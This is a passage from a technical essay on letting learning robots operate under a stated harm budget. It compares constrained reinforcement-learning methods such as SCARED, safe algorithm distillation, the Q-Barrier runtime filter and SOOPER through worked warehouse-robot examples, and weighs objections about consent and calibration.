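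Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their damage formulas only approximate real physics and that users have to enter the parameters for each object by hand. Their published parameters cover objects and the robot but not the human body, so the method helps with the listed hazards that a budget may cover, while injuries have to be handled by other means.

### Why state a budget at all

The argument for a budget starts from the claim that learning in an unfamiliar place involves some error. This is less obvious than it sounds, since a robot can learn a lot about danger without running into it. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, describe a robot that measures how dangerous each state is as it goes and predicts the danger of nearby states it has not yet visited. Their method assumes that danger $q$ changes gradually:

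$$|q(x) - q(z)| \le L\, d(x, z),$$

where $d(x,z)$ is the distance between two states and $L$ is a known constant. The robot enters a new state only if it expects to be safe there and to be able to return. A floor that slopes more and more steeply fits this assumption well. The low crossbar does not, because the contact force is zero until the gripper touches the bar and then jumps. The first premise therefore holds for hazards that give no warning, and only those errors need a budget. If a better camera would have revealed the crossbar, the owner should buy the camera.

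The next premise is that a fixed penalty hides how much error its user accepts. Balaji's penalty has the form

$$r = \mathcal{R}_{\text{task}} - w\,d,$$

and the group chose $w = 2$ for the plate. The penalty clearly worked, but nothing in that 2 told them in advance how often the plate would still suffer. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 for each box and pays 2 for each unit of cost. A shortcut that gains one extra box is then worth up to 5 units, the cost of one dropped item. If a manager raises the reward to 20 to speed up deliveries, the newly trained robot will accept two dropped items for the same gain, though nobody decided to allow more breakage.

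Under fairly mild conditions, some penalty weight leads to the same policy as any given budget, but the right weight depends on the task and its rewards, and nobody knows it before training. With a budget, the user states the allowed amount of harm directly, and the training algorithm finds the weight.

The last premise is that people can set, audit and change a stated budget without retraining the robot. SCARED's policies respond to budget changes in simulation, but other methods may not. When Moeini and colleagues varied the budget, a policy trained by imitation reacted inconsistently, and two methods that update their weights on site performed about the same whatever the budget. The user of a robot with a budget setting therefore has to check that the setting affects the robot's behavior. An inspector can audit each run simply by comparing its logged cost with the budget, but the log contains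 only the costs that the sensors registered.

Together, these premises support using a stated budget rather than a hidden penalty when the robot cannot foresee a harm and someone can repair it. They do not show that the robot should be learning in that aisle.

### Objections to budgeting harm

One objection is that a budget gives the robot permission to do harm. The objection has some merit, because a policy that maximises reward under a cap earns no extra reward for using less than the cap allows. If a careless reach saves two seconds and the run has one contact left in its budget, the optimal policy takes the risk. SCARED's cost per episode fell in simulation as its context grew, but the constraint does not require this.

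The owner can correct the incentive by keeping a small penalty on all costs alongside the budget, or by lowering the budget once the robot knows the aisle. The budget should be compared with the damage that human workers and frozen robots do, rather than with zero damage. They scrape shelves too, usually without anyone having agreed on an acceptable number, whereas a written budget at least gives someone the chance to reject the number.

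Consent is a more serious problem. The owner of the racks can accept scraped paint in exchange for faster deliveries, but a worker who passes the end of the aisle gets none of that benefit and may not know that a budget exists. The hard limits address the worst of this by ruling out any trade of injury for speed, but some risk remains because sensors fail and a box can burst and scatter glass into the next aisle.

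Standards offer a partial model for handling such risk. ISO lists employees (trade unions, for example) among the groups that could take part in drafting ISO 10218-2. No comparable process exists for the budget at a particular site, but the owner can show the hazard list and the budget to the people who work there, let them object before the first run, and keep the aisle empty while the robot learns. Customers in a shop cannot agree in this way, so the case for a budget is much weaker wherever the public has access.

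Critics can also object that different kinds of harm can't be added together. The health scale in OOPSIEVERSE, for example, measures how much of an object is ruined but not what it was worth, so a destroyed wineglass and a destroyed laptop both lose 100 points. Property damage can be compared in money. If repairing a scrape costs €4 and replacing a dropped item costs €20, it is fair to count the drop as five times the scrape. No such rate exists between scraped paint and a broken wrist, which is another reason to leave injuries out of the sum.

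Even for property, one kind of harm can replace another without changing the total cost. Suppose the robot averages one light contact per run and drops an item every fifth run. Its expected cost is $1 + 5/5 = 2$, which meets a budget of 2. At twelve runs an hour, that means 12 contacts and 2.4 dropped items. The robot could also avoid every rack and drop 4.8 items an hour at the same total cost. The difference would matter to a customer waiting for undamaged goods. Separate budgets of 1 contact and 0.2 dropped items per run would prevent this substitution, and the CMDP framework allows several constraints at once. SCARED uses a single cost, so its users would need an extended version.

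### Four ways to write the constraint

A budget of 2 can mean several different things, depending on what has to stay below it. SCARED limits the expected cost of each run. Since costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives the most that this can guarantee about a single run:

$$P(G_c \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[G_c]}{a}, \qquad P(G_c \ge 20) \le \frac{2}{20} = \frac{1}{10}.$$

A run that costs 20, the equivalent of four dropped items, can therefore happen up to one time in ten. The robot that hit the racks 20 times in every tenth aisle was an example of this worst case. If costs are whole numbers, a run exceeds the budget when it costs at least 3, which can happen up to two thirds of the time. A policy that costs 3 in two runs out of three and nothing in the third would still satisfy the constraint.

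A weaker constraint limits only the average over a deployment of $K$ runs:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)] \le \delta.$$

This would let the robot incur a cost of 13 in its first run and 1 in each of the next eleven. That partly makes sense, because the robot has most to learn in its first run, but it also concentrates the harm in the run the operator knows least about. If the owner wants to allow more cost at the start, it is safer to explicitly give the first run a larger budget and have someone watch it.

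Other constraints concern the bad runs directly. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst runs, for instance the worst tenth. For a level $p$ of 0.9 it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{p}(G_c) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(G_c-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst tenth begins, and the other term adds that tenth's average excess over $\nu$. For the robot that hits the racks 20 times in every tenth aisle, the CVaR is 20, ten times its expected cost. The disadvantage is that the estimate depends on only the worst runs, which would be five in a test of 50.

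The strictest constraint must hold almost surely, meaning with probability 1. For a whole run, this means $P(G_c \le \delta) = 1$. With a budget of 2 and a cost of 5 for a dropped item, the robot could never risk dropping anything, so it could lift almost no boxes. Such limits suit quantities that a controller can check at every moment, such as speed.

Shinde and colleagues write their constraint in this form, with the danger of the current state at or below a threshold at every step. Their method only bounds the probability of a violation, and it needs a good deal of prior knowledge. The robot must start in a set of states from which it can always stay safe, observe its own state fully and know how likely its actions are to lead to each new state. They also point out that many methods based on CMDPs produce a safe final policy without guaranteeing safety during learning. SCARED's constraint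 applies during adaptation on site, but it limits only the expected cost.

The table applies the constraints to four invented robots. The limit is 2 for the expected cost and the average cost, and 5 for the other constraints.

| Cost per run | Expected cost of each run | Average over twelve runs | CVaR, worst tenth | Almost sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it |
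| 0 in nine runs of ten, otherwise 20 | Meets it | Meets it | Fails (20) | Fails |
| 1 in 98 runs of 100, otherwise 20 | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it (4.8) | Fails |
| 13 in the first run, then 1 | Fails (13) | Meets it | Fails (13) | Fails |

For scraped shelves, limiting the expected cost is usually enough, because the owner's total bill over many runs depends on the average. If a run with a cost of 20 would stop work for the day, the owner should use a CVaR constraint, which here limits the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. Injury needs a limit that holds at every moment, which means limits on force, speed and distance.

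### Choosing the number

The budget is easiest to judge over a period longer than one run. A budget of 2 units per run allows an expected 24 units an hour, or 192 in an eight-hour shift. If each scrape costs €4, that comes to €768 per shift. An owner who would accept only €200 per shift has to lower the budget to about half a unit per run.

A budget this small creates a practical difficulty because a single contact leaves −0.5, a value the policy may never have seen in training. Moeini and colleagues evaluated SCARED with budgets from 1 to 10 in their grid world, 10 to 50 for simulated vehicles that had to find a goal among hidden obstacles, and 0 to 5 for simulated walking and running robots. A budget of 5 was therefore moderate in the grid world but below the tested range for the vehicles. A budget can only be interpreted with its cost scale, and the owner should ask for tests at the budget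 the robot will use.

Moeini and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties in their impact statement. The method works only where cost signals exist and someone can choose an appropriate budget, and they write that this choice may need domain knowledge or calibration. They also say the framework does not eliminate risk, particularly where there are unmodelled hazards or adversarial conditions, and that users should combine it with human oversight and other safety mechanisms.

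Engineers can begin calibration in simulation by running the policy at several budgets and recording how many boxes the robot brings in at each. If a budget of 2 brings in barely more boxes than a budget of 1, there is no reason to allow the extra contact. On site, the operator can start with the lower budget, keep people out of the aisle and compare the robot's log with the racks after the first few runs. If the log lists three contacts but the racks have seven new scrapes, the sensor or the cost rule needs fixing before anyone changes the budget.

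## Training the policy to learn within its budget

The policy network takes the owner's chosen budget as an additional input, but this number has no effect on the robot's actions unless the network has been trained to respond to it. Engineers can train the network to keep to the budget by trial and error in a simulator, with a penalty for exceeding the budget, or they can record a careful teacher and train the network to imitate it.

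### A price for each run

SCARED, the method of Moeini and colleagues, uses trial and error. The name stands for Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual. The method maximises reward subject to one cost constraint per episode. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward over all $K$ episodes, and let $g_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c(\tau_k)] - \delta$ be the expected cost of episode $k$ less the budget, which is positive if the episode is over budget. The standard way to handle such constraints is to turn each one into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

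$$\min_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K \ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi) - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\, g_k(\pi).$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ sets the penalty for each unit of expected cost in episode $k$. Training alternates between improving the policy under the current multipliers and updating the multipliers. Each multiplier rises if its episode is over budget and falls towards zero if it is under.

However, using a separate multiplier for every episode means the engineers have to fix the number of episodes before training starts. If they set up twelve multipliers for the warehouse robot's twelve runs, but some practice series end after eight, the last four multipliers get fewer updates than the others, so their values lag behind the policy's behaviour. In the grid test, Moeini and colleagues found this version less stable and harder to tune than their own method.

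### One multiplier and a hinge

The obvious fix, applying a single multiplier to the sum of the deviations from the budget, lets runs under budget offset runs over it. Suppose the budget is 5 and two runs have expected costs of 2 and 8. The deviations are −3 and +3, so their sum is zero and the penalty is zero whatever the multiplier, even though the second run is well over budget. The sum also rewards the policy for lowering the cost of the first run, which is already within budget, so the robot may fetch fewer boxes for no good reason.

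SCARED therefore counts only the excess. With $[x]_+ = \max\{x, 0\}$, the policy maximises

$$L_{\Sigma}(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\,[g_k(\pi)]_+ .$$

In the example the two terms are 0 and 3, so the penalty is $3\lambda$, and a run under budget can no longer offset one over it. Engineers call this function a hinge because its graph is flat up to the budget and then rises in a straight line.

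After each improvement of the policy, the multiplier changes according to the worst episode:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \left[\lambda_t + \eta\,\max_k g_k(\pi_{t+1})\right]_+ ,$$

where $t$ counts the rounds of training and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\lambda$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, a worst run that is 3 over budget raises $\lambda$ to 1.3. If the next policy's runs have expected costs of 4 and 4.5, the worst is half a unit under budget and $\lambda$ falls to 1.25. It falls only when every run is under budget. If the update used the sum of the hinges instead, $\lambda$ could never fall, because that sum is never negative.

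### What the theorem proves

A fixed point of this procedure is a policy and a multiplier that further rounds would leave unchanged. Moeini and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that the policy at every fixed point is an optimal solution of the constrained problem, and that every optimal solution belongs to some fixed point. The first assumption is that expected return and expected cost are bounded and vary continuously with the policy, and that an optimal policy within the budget exists. The second is that the original problem has no duality gap, meaning that the best reward within the constraints equals the value of the min-max problem above, and that the min-max problem has optimal multipliers.

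The first half of the proof shows that if $\lambda$ has stopped changing, the worst episode cannot be over budget, so every episode meets the constraint. For any policy that meets the constraint, the hinge terms are zero and $L_\Sigma$ equals the reward. A policy that maximises $L_\Sigma$ and stays within the budget therefore has the highest reward of all policies within the budget.

The other half depends on the penalty coefficient being high enough. Suppose the optimal separate coefficients for three runs are 3, 2 and 1, because extra cost early on gives the robot information it can use later. A single coefficient of 3 then removes any gain from going over budget in any of the runs. The method's name includes "exact penalty" because a finite coefficient is enough to enforce the constraint exactly. A squared penalty would be almost zero for a slight excess, so the policy would usually still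 go slightly over budget.

The theorem's claim that any $\lambda$ above the largest optimal value is sufficient is also slightly too strong. If the optimal policy stays strictly below budget in every run, a positive $\lambda$ keeps falling, and only $\lambda = 0$ is a fixed point. The proof checks only the smallest sufficient $\lambda$, so it still holds, and the error has no practical consequence.

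More importantly, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real robot will keep to its budget. Moeini and colleagues leave a full proof of convergence for later work, so training may not reach a fixed point. A finite training run improves the policy but probably doesn't perfect it. Even a perfect policy would limit only the expected cost, not the cost of a single run. The policy is also trained on a limited set of tasks, and the theorem doesn't show that it will keep to its budget in an aisle unlike those in training.

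### The training loop

In each round, the training program draws a simulated task and a budget and lets the policy attempt the task for a series of episodes, 50 in the grid test and 20 in the others. At every step the policy receives the state, the context and the remaining budget. The program stores the series and trains on a random batch of stored ones. A network called the reward critic, $Q$, learns to predict the reward still to come after an action, and a cost critic, $Q^c$, does the same for cost. The program then adjusts the policy to reduce

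$$-\,Q(s_t,\hat a_t) + \lambda\, v_e\, Q^{c}(s_t,\hat a_t),$$

where $\hat a_t$ is the policy's chosen action and $v_e$ is 1 if the episode went over budget and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore moves towards actions with high predicted reward and, in episodes that went over budget, away from actions with high predicted cost.

The theorem uses expected costs, while the program uses observed costs, including the largest episode cost in a series when it updates $\lambda$. This makes the program stricter than the formal constraint. If a robot's runs have an average cost of 1 but one run in 50 has a cost of 8, the robot meets a budget of 5 in expectation, yet that one run still raises $\lambda$. A policy trained this way may well be more cautious than its budget requires.

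The multiplier starts at zero, so collisions carry no penalty early in training. This is harmless in a simulator, but it rules out training SCARED from scratch among real racks.

The length of the context is another obstacle. SCARED's context holds 1,500 steps, enough for 50 grid episodes of up to 30 steps or 20 longer episodes of up to 75. The warehouse robot makes twice that many decisions in a single run. To fit an hour of work into 1,500 steps, its policy could decide only once every 2.4 seconds, and a simpler controller would have to carry out the movements in between. Shortening the context would probably hurt performance, because SCARED did poorly in the grid test when Moeini and colleagues cut its context to 150 steps.

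### The benchmarks

Moeini and colleagues built three families of simulated tasks in which the robot has to discover something it cannot sense.

| Benchmark | What the robot cannot sense | What incurs a cost | How the test differs from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom, a 9 × 9 grid | The goal and 25 obstacles | Each step onto an obstacle | Goals and obstacles lie near the edge instead of the centre |
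| SafeDarkMujoco, navigation with two robots, Point and Car | The goal and the obstacles, because the robot has no range sensor | Collisions with obstacles | Same change as in the grid |
| SafeVelocity, running with two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant | The speed limit | Running faster than the limit | New speed limits from the same range |

The move from centre to edge makes these tests harder than earlier ones. In older work on ICRL, researchers scattered the goals over the whole map and tested the network on unseen positions. A network trained with goals on the black squares of a chessboard, for example, can reach a goal on a white square by blending what it learned for the neighbouring squares. Here the probability of an obstacle at distance $d$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and to $e^{\alpha d}$ in the test, with $\alpha = 0.5$. A corner of the grid is about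 17 times less likely than the centre to get an obstacle in training, and about 17 times more likely in the test.

Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as $\alpha$ grows without limit. At $\alpha = 0.5$ they are still far from separate, with an overlap of about one half for a single obstacle on the nine-by-nine grid, according to the formula. The kind of hazard also stays the same, as if the warehouse robot met familiar racks in a new arrangement, which is easier than meeting a slippery floor for the first time. The running tasks are easier still, because the new speed limits lie within the range used in training.

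### How SCARED compared with other methods

The first of the three rival methods was safe algorithm distillation, or safe AD. Unlike in ordinary algorithm distillation, the recorded histories include costs and come from PPO-Lagrangian, a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. The user gives the network both a budget and a target for the reward still to come.

The other two methods update the weights on the test task. During training, MAML with a penalty looks for starting weights that can learn a new task in a few updates, and it subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward. SafeMeta computes each update with a formula designed to keep the policy safe throughout adaptation. Neither method gives its policy a record of earlier episodes.

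SCARED's return rose and its cost fell with more context in all five environments, and it outperformed the other methods overall. Safe AD also improved on both measures in the grid, but more slowly. In the navigation tasks its return improved but its cost did not fall, and with Ant its cost rose while its return declined. MAML with a penalty did not achieve both safety and good performance in any environment. SafeMeta earned high returns in the running tasks, but its safety violations did not decrease.

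Moeini and colleagues take the last two results as a sign that updating weights is not enough without a record of earlier episodes. They may be right, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the record, because SCARED's network may also have been much larger. They describe the rival networks' 205,510 weights as comparable to SCARED's, but elsewhere in the paper they put SCARED at about 6 million, roughly 29 times as many. Size may not explain much of the gap, since SCARED's results barely changed when they varied its network's size, but they did not test larger versions of the rivals.

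SCARED's return rose with the budget in every environment, and the largest episode cost in each series stayed close to the budget, with nearly all episodes within it. Its average cost was much lower. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, ran SCARED again as a baseline for a runtime filter and reported average costs over budgets drawn evenly from a range:

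| Environment | Range of budgets | Average budget | SCARED's average cost | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 1 to 15 | 8 | 1.66 | 21% |
| Point | 10 to 50 | 30 | 4.0 | 13% |
| Car | 10 to 50 | 30 | 2.95 | 10% |
| HalfCheetah | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 1.84 | 74% |
| Ant | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 1.34 | 54% |

The figures for Point and Car leave out the first one or two episodes, when costs tend to be highest. Even so, SCARED usually left most of its budget unused in the grid and navigation tasks. A program that raises the penalty in response to the highest-cost episode in a series would be expected to keep its worst episode near the limit and its average far below it.

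An owner who mainly wants to avoid damage may be happy with this caution, but the robot gets less work done. With a budget near 1 in the grid, SCARED's total return over a deployment stayed below 10. When Kwon and colleagues added their filter, which makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, the return passed 40 and the average cost stayed within the budget, so SCARED had given up a lot of reward it could have earned safely. SafeMeta, by contrast, exceeded its budget, with an average cost of around 6 for HalfCheetah when the budget was 1.

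### Learning from a teacher

Safe AD's network learned by imitating the training histories of PPO-Lagrangian, but those histories don't show how to search for a hidden goal at low safety cost or how to act when the budget is small. They show a policy improving over time under a fixed cost limit, which Moeini and colleagues set to zero for all the navigation and running tasks.

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) replaced those histories with recordings of a teacher they wrote themselves. The teacher searches for the hidden part of the task, exploring more when more of its budget remains. Once it finds this, it switches to an expert policy that accounts for the remaining budget. The teacher receives only the observations, rewards, costs and episode boundaries that the student will also receive. If the teacher knew where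 the obstacles were, the student would have to imitate detours that had no basis in its own input.

In the grid, the teacher tries a move it has not tried before with probability

$$p = 0.1 + 0.9\,\min\!\left(\frac{B}{15},\,1\right),$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget. With 15 left it always tries a new move, with 5 left it does so 40% of the time, and with nothing left 10% of the time. Otherwise it waits, but after two waits in a row it has to move. It never repeats a move that incurred a cost. After it reaches the goal for the first time, it follows the shortest known path that has no recorded cost.

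The navigation teacher plans routes on a map of its past collisions. While at least half of its budget remains, routes that pass near a past collision get only a small penalty. Once less than half remains, the penalty is so large that the teacher avoids those areas almost entirely.

In the running tasks, the teacher raises its speed every 25 steps as long as the budget covers another try. The first cost shows that it has passed the speed limit. From then on, it runs at the slowest speed known to incur a cost while the budget covers that cost, and otherwise at the fastest speed known to incur none. It therefore uses up its budget by design. A student that imitated such a teacher in a warehouse would accept scraping the racks whenever its budget allowed, which the owner may not want.

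### Recording the teacher under many budgets

The student also needs examples of what the teacher does with little budget left. Kwon and colleagues recorded one set of histories in which every episode started with the maximum budget, and another with a budget drawn at random for each history. In the grid, the maximum was 15 and the random budgets ran from 1 to 15. They then divided the possible combinations of remaining budget and reward still to come into 400 cells. The histories with varied budgets covered all 400, while those with a fixed budget covered 179.

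Training on varied budgets made Safe AD's student more capable in all five environments but safer in only two, the grid and HalfCheetah. In the grid, its return in the last three episodes rose by 0.167 to 0.894, and its average cost fell by about 0.8 to 3.85. Both improved in all three training runs. In HalfCheetah, the average return rose and the average cost fell. In the navigation tasks, the robot reached the goal nearly twice as often, but its cost rose by about 0.8 for Point and 1.5 for Car. With Ant, both return and cost rose.

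Some of the improvement may come simply from the range of budgets in the training data, since the tests used budgets from the whole range and the fixed-budget student had only seen episodes that started at the top of it. That is already a good reason for a robot maker to record many budgets. How much the teacher's two phases contribute is unknown, because Kwon and colleagues did not test a teacher that ignores its budget. Their students did much better than the original safe AD with Car and in the running tasks, but the two were tested on different tasks, and the original had trained on only 8 tasks per environment, against at least 64 for the new students.

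A better teacher did not always produce a safer student. Kwon and colleagues recorded a strong and a weak version of each teacher, and the strong one had lower costs in every environment. In HalfCheetah, a student of the strong teacher alone earned a return of 462.5, against 166.4 for a student of the weak one, but its average cost was 8.41 instead of 4.90. Even the strong teachers sometimes exceeded their own budgets, in about 5% of episodes in the grid environment and 12.7% in Car, and a student learns to imitate those episodes too. The same paper proposes A-Lag, a correction that makes costly actions less likely while the robot runs.

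### Choosing between a simulator and a teacher

No one has compared SCARED with the new form of distillation on the same tasks. Kwon and colleagues left SCARED out because it learns by practising in the training environments, while their students learn only from recordings. They also used a larger grid than the original (13 × 13 cells with 50 obstacles), so the published returns and costs do not show which method is better.

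A robot maker who chooses SCARED needs a simulator that reproduces the site's hazards and assigns costs to them. If simulated boxes never slip out of the gripper, the policy won't practice preventing slips. But nobody needs to know a good search strategy in advance, because training can discover one.

It is unclear how much practice SCARED needs. Moeini and colleagues report about 1 million steps in the grid, compared with 4 million for safe AD. In the later shielding experiments, Kwon and colleagues describe SCARED's original training as 3,000 rounds of 1,500 steps, or 4.5 million steps, for each training environment. At ten decisions per second, even 1 million steps would take a real robot about 28 hours, and it would face little or no penalty for collisions during the first of those hours.

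For distillation, the maker needs engineers who can write a teacher for each kind of task. They have to decide how the teacher searches, what its expert does and which event ends the search. Reaching the goal ends the search in the grid because it reveals where the goal is, but no single event shows that the robot understands a warehouse aisle. The robot may have learned about the low crossbar but not about the smooth patch of floor, so the engineers would probably need separate search rules for racks, floors and loads.

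A written teacher has a practical advantage for safety because people can inspect it. They can read its rules, replay its histories and remove any they find unacceptable before the student trains on them. They could also avoid some of the simulator's errors by recording the teacher on real robots, but this would take a lot of robot time. In each navigation task, the main student trained on roughly 3 million steps from 128 layouts, or nearly 90 hours at ten decisions per second. Distillation has not yet removed the need for a simulator. Kwon and colleagues recorded everything in simulation, and outside the grid their teachers relied on movement controllers that had trained in simulation for 6 to 30 million steps.

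A maker with a good simulator but no clear search strategy should probably start with SCARED, because its costs in the worst episodes stayed close to the budget in the original tests. A teacher makes more sense when skilled operators already have a safe routine for unfamiliar aisles, such as approaching slowly, testing a grip and backing off at the first contact.

If the simulator is too inaccurate for either method, the robot has to do some of its practice on the real machine. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method from ETH Zurich that makes this safer, although it updates the policy's weights rather than relying on context. SOOPER starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. Before each action the learning policy proposes, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come if the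 robot takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 2 and one contact so far, the action would go ahead at an estimate of 0.7 but not at 1.3.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the robot's movements follow smooth laws with known bounds, that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are correct and that the cautious policy is safe. In five repetitions on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. Records of such training could serve as histories for distillation, since they show improvement on real hardware at a controlled cost. Engineers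 would have to record them under many budgets, or the student would have the same gaps in its training data as the original safe AD.

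## Checking each action while the robot runs

A policy trained to respond to its budget still samples its actions from a probability distribution. SCARED's training makes high-cost actions less likely when little of the budget remains, but the policy doesn't compare an action's predicted cost with the remaining budget before the robot moves. Even a small chance of a high-cost action at each decision adds up over a run. Suppose the warehouse robot has one contact left, and its policy gives a careless reach a probability of 0.1% at each decision. Over a run of 3,000 decisions, the robot has about a 95% chance of making at least one such reach. A runtime filter, also called a shield, lowers this risk by checking, reweighting or replacing each action before the robot carries it out.

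### Weighing actions against the remaining budget

Kwon and colleagues designed a filter of this kind, Q-Barrier, with SCARED as the underlying policy. An encoder compresses the context and the current state into a short list of numbers, the latent state $z_t$. The policy proposes actions from one version of this list. Four networks called cost critics use another version, and each estimates the total cost still to come in the episode if the robot takes a given action. Q-Barrier uses the highest of the four estimates, $\hat Q^{+}$. If three critics predict a cost of about 1 for a reach and the other predicts 3, Q-Barrier uses 3, which makes it cautious where the estimates differ.

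The margin of an action $a$ is the remaining budget less this estimate, and the filter uses it to adjust the policy's probabilities:

$$m_t(a) = b_t - \hat Q^{+}(z_t, a), \qquad P(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-[-m_t(a)]_+} .$$

The filter keeps an action's full weight unless the action is predicted to exceed the remaining budget, in which case the weight falls exponentially with the size of the excess. In the grid test, the filter assigns a weight to every possible move. A robot arm has infinitely many possible movements, so the filter samples eight from the policy and weights them by the exponential factor alone, because the sampling already favours movements that are more probable under the policy.

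Suppose the remaining budget is 2 and the policy proposes three actions with equal probability and predicted costs of 1, 3 and 6. Their margins are 1, −1 and −4, so their weights are 1, $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.02$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The robot still chooses an overspending action in about 28% of such cases.

The version that Kwon's group ran is more lenient than this formula. It multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 in the grid and running tasks and by 1.5 in the navigation tasks before it computes the margin. Applied to the same three actions, the variants give these probabilities:

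| Rule | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 6 | Chance of overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining budget as it stands | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 28% |
| Remaining budget × 1.25 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 39% |
| Remaining budget × 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 51% |
| Hard version, budget as it stands | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The filter's strictness also depends on the units of cost. If the owner counted each scrape as 10 instead of 1 and raised the budget to match, the margins would be ten times as large. The robot would then overspend in only about one such case in 22,000, even though nothing about the aisle had changed. Q-Barrier's code has a scaling factor for costs, and an owner who changes the cost scale has to check how strict the filter is afterwards.

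The hard version excludes every action with a negative margin. If no actions remain, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted cost, so it can still exceed the safety budget. It performed about the same as the soft version in most tests, but on the simulated HalfCheetah its return and cost were both higher. Small errors in the critics can move an action across the threshold, which may explain why the hard version was not safer there.

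### When every proposal is too costly

Actions with a negative margin were much rarer in the tests than in the example, because the policy seldom proposed them. While some budget remained, the robot took such an action in 0.9% of decisions in the grid, 0.2% with Point, 0.4% with Car and 2.7% with Ant, but 22.5% with HalfCheetah. These figures use the enlarged budget, so in the navigation tasks a predicted cost up to 50% over the remaining budget counts as acceptable.

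HalfCheetah exceeds its safety budget mostly because the policy often proposes no action that passes the filter, rather than because the filter is soft. In about 21% of its decisions, none of the eight proposed movements passed, and drawing sixteen didn't help. The filter can't correct this because it only chooses among the policy's proposals. For the warehouse robot, engineers could add a fixed option to every set of proposals, such as slowing to a halt with the load held low. The critics would need training on that option too, or their estimates of its cost would be unreliable.

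### The one-step bound

Kwon and colleagues prove how much of the margin survives one step. Let $M_{t+1}$ be the best margin available among the next proposals. Then

$$M_{t+1} \;\ge\; m_t(a_t) - \Delta_t - L\,\varepsilon .$$

Here $\Delta_t$ measures the inconsistency in the critics' predictions. It is positive if the cost the robot has just incurred, plus the lowest cost the critics predict from the next state, exceeds what they predicted before the action. The other error comes from a network that predicts the next latent state with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. $L$ limits how sharply the critics' estimates can change with the latent state.

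The action with a predicted cost of 1 and a remaining budget of 2 has a margin of 1. If the robot touches a rack, which costs 1, and the critics now predict at least 0.2 more, then $\Delta_t$ is 0.2. If the prediction error adds 0.1, the next margin is at least $1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7$. For the action with a predicted cost of 3, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −1.3, which doesn't rule out going over budget.

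The errors accumulate over an episode. An average error of 0.001 per decision would come to 3 over the warehouse robot's 3,000 decisions, more than its budget of 2. The episode bound also adds a term for every choice that uses more of the budget than another available choice would. In a related check on the test tasks, the critics' estimates were consistent from one step to the next in about 90% of steps for Point, Car and Ant, but in only 72% for the grid and 71% for HalfCheetah. The theorem uses the true remaining budget, while the code uses an enlarged one, and Kwon and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee the safety of the running system.

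### Results with SCARED as the base policy

The filter worked best in the grid and with Ant. In the grid, average cost fell from 1.66 to 0.87 per episode while average return rose from 0.62 to 0.90. With Ant, cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34 and return rose by 31%. HalfCheetah's cost fell by 81%, from 1.84 to 0.35, but mainly because the robot did less, and its return fell by 39%. The errors in its latent predictions were at least five times those in any of the other four tasks, which Kwon's group thinks made the filter overcautious.

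In the two navigation tasks, the filter at first raised the cost, which stayed above SCARED's until the third episode in Point and the second in Car. From then on, the filter lowered the average cost by 25% in Point and 20% in Car. Over whole deployments at a range of budgets, the reductions were only 2.1% and 1.0%, so the extra cost at the start seems to have cancelled most of the later reduction. This is a serious weakness for a robot that clears its context in every new aisle, because it would repeat those high-cost first episodes each time.

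Part of the gain comes from extra training rather than the filter. Alongside the critics, Kwon's group trained the encoder to predict the next state, reward and cost. In a separate comparison in the grid, this training alone raised return from 0.63 to 0.81 but raised cost from 1.66 to 2.00. Adding the filter lowered cost to 0.92 and raised return to 0.90.

The filter also does not protect a policy that runs for more episodes than its training covered. The Point and Car policies had trained on about 20 episodes of context. When Kwon and colleagues ran them for 100 episodes, dropping the oldest steps to keep the context the same length, Point's average cost rose from 1.7 in episode 20 to 11.5 in episode 100. Car's return fell from 0.91 to 0.04 by episode 50. An operator should therefore clear the context before a deployment exceeds the number of episodes covered in training, even if the robot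 seems to be doing well.

### Raising the penalty after an expensive run

A-Lag, which Kwon and colleagues developed for policies trained by distillation, needs less machinery. It adds one output to the network, a cost head that predicts the immediate cost $\hat c$ of each action. A multiplier $\lambda$ then determines how strongly predicted cost counts against an action:

$$\pi_\lambda(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}, \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\lambda_k + \eta\,\frac{G_c(\tau_k) - \delta}{B_{\max}},\; 0,\; \lambda_{\max}\right).$$

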